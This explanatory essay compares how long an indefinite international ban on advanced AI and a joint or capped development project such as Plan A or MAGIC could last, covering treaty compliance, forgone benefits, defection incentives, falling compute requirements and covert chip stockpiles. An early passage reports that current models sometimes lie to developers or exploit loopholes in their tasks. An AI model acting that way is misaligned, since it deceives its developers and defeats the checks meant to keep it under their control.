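# How long an indefinite AI ban or a joint AI project could last

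## The two arrangements and what it means for one to last

Two kinds of international agreement could keep anyone from building dangerously capable AI too soon. The first is an indefinite ban on developing AI above a set level of capability or training scale. The second bans the same development almost everywhere but allows a sanctioned outlet, which is development that the parties permit under shared rules. The strongest sanctioned outlet is a joint project, a single AI programme that several states own or run together. No government has agreed to either arrangement, but researchers have drafted both in some detail. Part of their disagreement over which to prefer is about how long each would last.

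Companies train today's AI models using an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips and the computing capacity they provide are usually called compute. Researchers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

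The case for stopping starts from the claim that alignment is hard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot debug it that way, and nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. Developers already fail at easier versions of the problem. Users get round the safeguards on leading models, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. The worst failures may appear only in systems so capable that humans could not recover from a mistake.

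A cautious developer gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint US-Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Because these delays are short, there is interest in stopping everyone at once. Centralising development is another answer, since a single project with no rivals can spend as long on safety as its owners will tolerate.

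All of this assumes that superintelligence is a real prospect, which many people doubt. That doubt is the loudest objection in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses to one such plan. Mowshowitz thinks the doubters are wrong but agrees that, given what they believe, they should oppose the plan outright.

### Three proposals

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low by the standards of the time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a model after its main run.

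To make the limits enforceable, member states would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. They would also restrict research, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. The restrictions would cover methods that greatly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across distant sites. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate from sanctions to narrow cyber or military strikes.

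People could go on using the AI they already have, and developers could still build narrow systems for jobs such as medical diagnosis or driving. But Scher and colleagues write that the measures they drafted would not be enough if someone had already trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. Governments would then need more invasive measures to control the running of models as well as their training. "Existing AI" means whatever exists when the agreement takes effect, so allowing it gets riskier the longer states wait.

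The draft has no expiry date and is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. A conference would review the agreement every three years. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

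The Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium, or MAGIC, is a joint AI project proposed in October 2023. ("Artificial general intelligence" is AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would fund it collectively, run it under high security and share the benefits equitably among themselves, while a global moratorium stopped all other advanced development. Narrow AI would stay legal everywhere. The proposal doesn't set out rules for enforcing the moratorium or address whether states would accept one, so anyone estimating how long MAGIC would last has to supply most of the terms.

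The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, falls between these two designs. The project calls this year-by-year scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan has "multiple companies across multiple countries" moving slowly towards superintelligence, whereas MAGIC has one laboratory.

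In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal around 2029. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, the deal begins with both countries declaring their compute and the whole world temporarily stopping the training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a research transparency rule. Leading companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights private.

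Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text, describes its steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that each side can audit. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Existing companies go on training models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together and by the same amount. Around 2035 the countries pause, with AI at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and spend the next several years using those systems to work on alignment. In about 2040, if they are very certain that this work has succeeded, they hand some sovereign powers to aligned AIs, including a veto over nuclear launches, and the move to superintelligence begins.

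Plan A also has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each owner would be expected to destroy its chips rather than lose them.

The same authors describe a complete shutdown called Plan S. The *Executive summary* calls it a permanent pause, but the passages it quotes are more modest. They say that the best versions of Plan S assume the deal will end some day, stop progress first, and resume it once the world has had several years to work out a safe path. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but recommend Plan A, mainly because they expect a complete stop to be less stable. They say that a reader who trusts the deal to hold and sees little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on should prefer Plan S.

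Some people choose between the plans for reasons other than durability. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also prefers Plan S, because he thinks humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. If he is right, Plan A could hold perfectly until 2040 and still end in disaster.

### A scale of outlets

These proposals differ in how much AI development they allow. The strictest version would let people use existing models but not build more capable ones, and the MIRI draft comes very close to this. A less strict version would also let states pool safety research without building stronger systems. The MIRI draft includes a little of this, since its technical body would develop better verification methods and could test new models in secure conditions. Capped national development, as in Plan A, would allow more, with each country's companies building under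 a common ceiling. A single joint project such as MAGIC would allow the most development.

"Open" here refers to what the parties may build together, not how many people may build it. MAGIC allows the most ambitious work of the four but the fewest builders.

The proposals also move along the scale over time. Plan A begins with a worldwide halt to training, so in its first months it is close to Plan S. The MIRI draft begins with a ban but could lead to a joint project, because one of its suggested conditions for lifting the ban is a monitored global project.

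The ban on everyone outside the outlet stays the same along the whole scale. MAGIC needs a moratorium on all other laboratories. Plan A needs every large cluster of chips inside an audited data centre, and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, describe it as a deal "to ban runaway intelligence explosions", the rapid gains that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. Either arrangement therefore has to find any covert project, meaning secret AI development by a party or an outsider. Under Plan A, such a project would use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never locate. An outlet may make the ban easier or harder to sustain but cannot replace it, so the comparison is between a ban that permits little AI development and one that permits a great deal.

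### Three senses of lasting

Suppose the MIRI draft takes effect, and ten years later the United States and China are still members, inspectors still visit the data centres, and the review conferences meet on schedule. Has the agreement lasted if one of the two countries has been running a covert project for the past six years?

The treaty has lasted ten years so far, but all its parties complied with it for only the first four. It is still keeping superintelligence from existing, and will continue to unless the covert project succeeds. The example is realistic, since the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons while that treaty stayed in force.

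"Lasting" can mean that the treaty stays in force, that the parties comply, or that the dangerous capability stays unbuilt. Some of these can hold while others fail.

| What happens | Treaty in force? | Parties comply? | Capability unbuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party runs a covert project that has not succeeded | Yes | No | Yes, so far |
| A party openly suspends its obligations but builds nothing dangerous | Yes | No | Yes |
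| A country outside the treaty builds superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| A training run below the legal limit unexpectedly produces it | Yes | Yes, as to the limit | No |
| The treaty expires and nobody resumes development | No | No duties remain | Yes |

The second row has a recent parallel in nuclear arms control. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, but the treaty remained in force until it expired in 2026.

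The last column is the purpose of a ban and the hardest to observe. Anyone can look up whether a treaty is in force. Establishing compliance takes inspectors and intelligence agencies, and they can miss things. Proving that no secret superintelligence programme exists is harder still. Governments will act on what they suspect as well as on what they know, so a treaty could collapse even if nobody had cheated. Scher and colleagues write that leaders may have to weigh the risk that someone else's covert project succeeds under the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

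The third sense needs a small change for arrangements with an outlet, because their members may intend to build the capability eventually. For Plan A or MAGIC, the test is whether anyone builds it outside the agreed process or before the agreed safeguards are ready. No column in the table covers the case where the treaty is in force, every party complies, and the approved project itself builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. That outcome, which Soares fears from Plan A, would be a misjudgement about safety rather than a failure to last.

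How long an agreement needs to last depends on how it is meant to end. A fixed-term agreement can end without anyone breaking it, as New START did, because it lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it. An indefinite agreement lasts until someone withdraws or the parties agree to stop. A conditional agreement also has no end date, but it is meant to end when a stated condition is met. The MIRI draft is meant to be conditional but is written as an indefinite agreement. Its conditions are open to debate, and any fundamental change would need the consensus of its Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either country could presumably keep the ban in place by refusing to agree that alignment was solved, though either could also leave with a year's notice.

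Plan A is also conditional rather than fixed-term, despite its prominent dates. It uses the date 2040 partly for the sake of the story, and Alexander writes that if trustworthy AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them until 2100. By then those AIs would be helping to maintain the deal, so human governments would have to sustain it by themselves only from 2029 to about 2040, or about eleven years.

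The two arrangements therefore need to last for different lengths of time. Plan A succeeds if it holds for eleven years and the alignment work gets done in that time. The MIRI draft may have to hold for several decades, and a ban that lasted fifteen years would have failed if alignment took twenty. Comparing only how long each lasted would make that ban look more durable than a Plan A that ended on schedule.

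### Where governments stand in late 2026

At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is easy to misread because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese State Council uses "AI" where the White House uses "Super Intelligence".

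In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks would cover methods of testing models and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, and that the two countries would keep competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews' copy of the earlier story). A week after Bessent's remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert line or what would happen after an alert (Elias Mercer, EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

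China has shown no more interest in a halt. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was milder the next day, saying that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, takes the risks seriously, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The preference for the United Nations fits awkwardly with the MIRI draft and Plan A, which both put the United States and China in charge.

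MIRI has sketched a route from the present to its full agreement. The incident channel resembles an early stage of that route, in which senior officials open secure lines of communication. At that stage the two governments would also tell each other about the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. Neither government has publicly offered to share this information.

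## Whether the benefits given up wear a ban down

A ban on advanced AI costs its members something every year, and the cost may rise. The argument that this would eventually break a ban runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI that the ban forbids becomes more valuable each year.
2. Governments and firms notice what they are missing.
3. Their fear of superintelligence doesn't grow to match, because a working ban prevents the accidents that would have shown the danger was real.
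4. Eventually some state decides that it would be better off outside.

Nobody has to be reckless or dishonest for this to happen. One capable state has to change its mind.

### How much a ban gives up

The loss from a ban is the gap between the AI people could have had and the AI they are allowed to keep. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft gives up useful capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. But it leaves existing and narrow AI legal, and businesses take years to absorb a new technology. Rodriguez and Cox write that even AI frozen at today's level would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. If so, AI would keep changing people's work for a long time under a ban, which would make the loss harder to notice.

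The benefits of the forbidden AI might also come slowly. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones thinks automating intelligence could well speed up economic growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. Desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the effects of a short delay. In one scenario, an AI company puts its computing power into safety research before resuming development at the usual pace. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Part of the loss comes from taking chips away from customers, which a ban wouldn't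 require. But Gan's company eventually reaches the capabilities it would have had without the delay, while under an indefinite ban the gap could keep growing.

The largest potential loss is probably medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it now would then give people alive today more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). When Bostrom also considers that waiting could make AI safer, he finds that some delay is often best, but usually less than ten years.

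Higher consumption is a weaker reason to gamble. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. If people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their consumption, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best to stop at once in both cases. Jones finds that AI that extends lives can justify much larger risks, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer.

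The pressure to lift a ban may therefore depend heavily on how well legal, narrow AI does at medicine. Bostrom notes that people would lose much less by waiting if it produced good treatments for ageing. If medical progress stalled, patients and their families would have a strong reason to want the ban lifted.

### Who would notice

People rarely miss benefits they have never had, such as a medicine that nobody has invented. The essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives the regulation of American nuclear power as an example of a costly restraint that lasted. That regulation probably slowed US growth over 45 years, but other industries kept the economy growing.

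Firms would notice the lost benefits sooner. In a post, MIRI warns that firms in countries outside its proposed agreement could undercut rivals in countries that join, and that firms that stood to lose out would lobby their governments not to join. The same firms could presumably lobby a member government to leave. MIRI's remedies include banning imports of AI services from non-members and giving members access to shared computing power.

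Leaders may also have personal reasons to notice the benefits given up under a ban. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old and the sick gain most from an early AI launch, and in late 2026 Trump is 80 and Xi is 73.

Societies sometimes accept very large economic losses for safety. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2026) notes how much output countries gave up to stop a pandemic disease that killed around 0.3% of those infected. It also reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much to spend on reducing AI risk. The best amount came out slightly above 8% of GDP, though in about a third of the simulations it was zero. The pandemic is an imperfect guide to an AI ban because governments could point to deaths every day, while a successful ban would leave them no death toll to cite. Most governments also lifted their pandemic restrictions within two or three years.

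### Whether the fear would fade

After ten years of a successful ban, no superintelligence would have hurt anyone, but officials would have no easy way to show that the ban was the reason. Bostrom raises a version of this problem, warning that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says the perceived danger of AI is rising. It cites a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll that year in which 61% of Americans thought AI put humanity at risk, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. But all of this happened while companies were releasing more capable models every few months. These examples are decent evidence that governments might adopt a ban, but much weaker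 evidence that they would stay afraid once the ban had stopped the releases.

Fear of AI might persist under a ban, because criminals would go on misusing existing models and inspectors might catch somebody running a covert project. Alignment research would also continue, and if it went well, leaders would be right to worry less. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Governments might therefore struggle to tell whether a ban had served its purpose or they had just grown tired of it.

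### Whether an informed state would leave

MIRI's researchers reply that a state that understood the danger would gain nothing by leaving a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case most clearly. It argues that whoever builds superintelligence with anything like current methods dies along with everyone else, so defecting is suicide. It adds that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them against its enemies.

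The supplement concedes that some state might gamble if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It argues that these are not the real odds. But a state acts on the odds its leaders believe, so the reply has to hold for the range of odds they might believe.

A simple calculation shows how much leaders' beliefs matter. Suppose staying in the ban is worth 0, building superintelligence safely is worth 1, and catastrophe is worth −10. If leaders put the chance of catastrophe at *p*, the expected value of leaving is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. Roussel and colleagues, drawing on surveys of AI researchers, assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, leaving has an expected value of 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so the state stays. The table also shows what happens if the value of success doubles.

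| Chance of catastrophe that leaders accept | Value of leaving if success is worth 1 | Value of leaving if success is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −9.45 | −9.40 |
| 15% | −0.65 | +0.20 |
| 5% | +0.45 | +1.40 |

Leaders who put the risk at 15% would change their minds about a ban if their estimate fell below about 9% or if the value of success rose above about 1.8. That value would take 12 years to reach 1.8 if it grew by 5% a year, and six years at 10%. For leaders who believe the risk is 95%, success would have to be worth 190, which would take 55 years even at 10% growth. The penalty of 10 is arbitrary, and a larger one would make every state more patient. Still, MIRI's reply is very strong for leaders who share MIRI's view of the odds, but fairly fragile for those who hold the more common view that the risk is around 5% to 15%.

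The calculation leaves out how other countries would respond, which mostly favours staying. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a coalition of major powers could deter even a leader who thought the danger was exaggerated, by making clear that it would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. Under MIRI's terms, a departing state would also have to help neutralise its large chip clusters before it left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that if the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a defection, the defector gains little lead and ends up in a dangerous race. This is less reassuring if the defector has spent years preparing in secret.

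Rivalry can also work against a ban. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. In one case, the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. A country that expects its rival to pause then does better by pausing too if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it expects its rival to race, pausing is the better choice only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, a ban holds while each country trusts the other to pause, but it can collapse if they lose that trust, even if AI has become no more valuable.

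The country that is behind has more reason to leave the ban. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries made the same choice, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 3.6 for the country behind, while the leader has no reason to race against a paused rival.

These thresholds are probably too favourable to an indefinite ban. In the model, a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence, but more slowly and safely, so nobody gives up the benefits for good. The countries also choose only once, whereas Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game played over time, pausing would stay rational only until further safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

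### A ban that lasts too long

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes long pauses, has the opposite worry. He argued in 2023 that moratoria on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. He put the chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

One reason is that nobody knows how to prove a new AI system safe, so a ban that waits for proof would continue by default. Meanwhile, chips and ideas would accumulate, so the longer the ban lasted, the bigger the jump in capabilities people would expect when it ended, and the more nervous they would be about ending it. Barnett gives the example of Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which became part of a complete phase-out.

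Bostrom describes another way this could happen. Each group of leaders might want superintelligence eventually but not today, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Competition would normally end the delay, but an international body with sole control over the timing could keep postponing. The MIRI draft carries some of this risk, since the United States and China would each have a veto.

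Barnett thinks an indefinite ban would be hard to sustain, because as training gets cheaper, maintaining one for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. So Barnett fears that governments would never choose to lift the ban and would use increasingly oppressive methods to keep it. If that is right, the benefits given up would put much less pressure on governments to lift it than the erosion argument assumes.

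### What other moratoria gave up

Past moratoria give some idea of which worry is more realistic.

| Moratorium | Dates | Outcome | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974–1975 | Scientists replaced it with safety rules | Potentially very large |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | 2014–2017 | The government replaced it with case-by-case review, then paused funding again in 2025 | Scientific, with little commercial value |
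| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Informal pause 1958–1961, treaty since 1963 | The pause collapsed, but the treaty has held | Small, because underground tests stayed legal |
| Human germline editing | National bans, mostly since the 1990s | Largely held, with one known breach in 2018 | Small so far |
| Commercial whaling | Since 1986 | Still in force, but Japan left in 2019 | Small and shrinking |

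Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is the closest to AI in economic value. Leading biologists called for the pause in July 1974, and a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules the following February. During the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which went on to launch the biotechnology industry. The moratorium with the most economic value at stake therefore lasted about seven months. But the biologists ended it because they thought they had found safe ways to work, and no country broke it for profit, so its short length is weaker evidence against a lasting AI ban than it seems.

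Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, had no large industry waiting to use it, so it is more useful as evidence about public fear. The US government lifted a pause on funding in 2017, then paused funding again after years of argument over whether covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Public fear can return, though in this case it did so only after a pandemic.

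The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little under the test ban of 1963. They went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground and kept improving their weapons. Legal AI would also relieve some of the pressure on an AI ban, but much less than underground testing did for the test ban, because narrow systems couldn't do everything that superintelligence could.

Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, has also been fairly easy to give up, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies, who were born in 2018. Bans on germline editing may soon face a harder test, because in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

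Germany's nuclear phase-out resembles an AI ban more closely than most of the moratoria in the table, because what it banned suddenly became more valuable. Energy prices soared in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies. The government kept the last three reactors running only three and a half months longer than planned, then closed them in April 2023. So a ban can last even when the benefits given up grow. But Germany could burn coal and import electricity, and closing the reactors didn't give a rival a decisive military advantage.

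Barnett's two categories don't fit all of these cases. The first pause on nuclear testing collapsed before a lasting treaty replaced it, and the gain-of-function pause ended and later came back. The whaling moratorium is the oddest case, because it hardened and a member then left for that reason.

Japan left the International Whaling Commission after failing to get the commission's moratorium on whaling lifted, not for the money. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s but only a few thousand tonnes a year by the time Japan left. The commission had adopted the moratorium as a temporary measure and planned to reassess whale stocks by 1990. Its scientists later worked out a method for setting safe catch limits, but the members never agreed to lift the ban. Japan asked again in September 2018, lost the vote, and announced its departure that December.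 An AI ban could lose a major power in the same way if that country decided that alignment was solved and the others refused to agree.

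## How cheaper AI weakens monitoring and shortens warning

A ban can also weaken while every government still wants it. The MIRI draft sets its limits in FLOP, but the FLOP needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data. If this algorithmic progress continued under a ban, a capability that requires a large data centre today would eventually require only a few machines in an office.

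Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the most the draft allows, would in about 4.2 years take 10²² FLOP, the bottom of the monitored range. After ten years, it would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The draft allows 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, together they would take four years to train that model today. They would take two weeks after 4.2 years of algorithmic progress, and about 35 minutes after ten years.

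That model wouldn't be dangerous, since companies have already trained larger ones. The worry is about superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would reach the draft's upper limit after 8.4 years and drop below the monitored range after 12.6. If it fell tenfold each year, those times would be four years and six.

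Governments could lower the limits to keep up, but to maintain the same assurance they would also have to cut the 16-chip allowance to a third of its size each year, and it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

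### How fast the compute needed is falling

The threefold estimate is based on models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the main training run. Newer estimates vary, but most are higher.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a rate of about threefold a year, but from the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The fall is about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and counting only open models, whose prices reflect competition more evenly.

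Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, now thinks the rate is much higher. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell either 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the results. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. A similar calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold.

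Researcher Anson Ho also guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. The table shows how long a model at the draft's upper limit would take to fall into the unmonitored range at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly drop | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 years |
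| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20× (range 2× to 200×) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks researchers would need for a long comparison. Ho notes that fitting a line through a handful of models can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold drop in a year. One critic argued that the rate in Ho's earlier paper could be up to nine times too fast.

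### Which rate matters for a ban

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute.

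Under a ban that worked, there would be no superintelligence to distil, so the higher estimates probably overstate how quickly the first superintelligence would become cheap to build. They do show how quickly existing capabilities might spread, which matters more if the ban starts late, when existing models are already dangerous.

A cap on training might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend, the study attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that improve efficiency more in bigger training runs. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come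 from new ideas came from companies spending more on compute, which a ban would prevent.

Ho finds the argument plausible but the evidence thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their results are extrapolated to 10²³. AI also improved over the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap on training would probably slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but there is no good reason to expect the fall to stop. If a ban capped training but left research alone, a threefold fall each year seems a reasonable guess, though the true rate could be several times higher or somewhat lower.

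### Whether limits on research could hold

The MIRI draft restricts research in order to slow algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than steady ones. If the compute needed fell by exactly threefold every year, governments would see the agreement weakening and could adjust it. But the transformer alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. Another advance of that size would shorten the 4.2 years in the example to 2.4, perhaps with little warning. Somebody might also find a way to build AI without deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Scher and colleagues expect such a method to need far less compute, and concede that the agreement wouldn't be robust if it worked.

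Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had been doing restricted research.

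Monitoring chips would help here too. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so researchers couldn't find them in small experiments and then scale them up. If future advances are similar, even brilliant researchers working in secret would struggle to make the most important discoveries without access to chips.

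Research restrictions look weaker against AI that can do research itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that companies may be able to automate work on algorithms relatively early, which could speed up progress further. If a ban left existing AI in use, people could then use legal AI to do illegal research, and governments would learn much less from tracking a few thousand experts. Scher and colleagues group such AI with models that are dangerous merely to run, which need stricter controls. Research restrictions would therefore be much easier to enforce if the ban began before such systems existed.

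Research restrictions could therefore plausibly hold back steady progress for years, especially alongside a cap on training, but they offer much less protection against a single cheap new idea. A long ban would have to withstand that risk for several decades, and Plan A for about eleven years.

### How much compute could stay hidden

A covert project also needs chips, and published estimates of how many it could get seem to conflict. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), Plan A's inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips. But the AI Futures Project's own modelling gives a competently run Chinese covert project a median of only about 0.5% of world compute, and the group thinks the figure for an American one is probably similar.

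These figures probably measure different things. The 1.5% seems to cover all the chips that inspectors couldn't account for, whoever owned them. The 0.5% is what one government could gather for one project, and no government could collect every such chip. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about a podcast interview with the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, which fits either estimate.

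Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one H100 chip.) The percentages would then translate as follows:

| Quantity | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All untracked chips | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Median for a Chinese covert project | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |

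Smuggling gives a rough check on these numbers. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. So hundreds of thousands of chips could realistically escape one government's records. But the smugglers didn't face inspectors inside China, and under a deal China would be expected to declare these chips. Even so, the smuggled chips would make it harder for American officials to know whether a Chinese declaration was complete.

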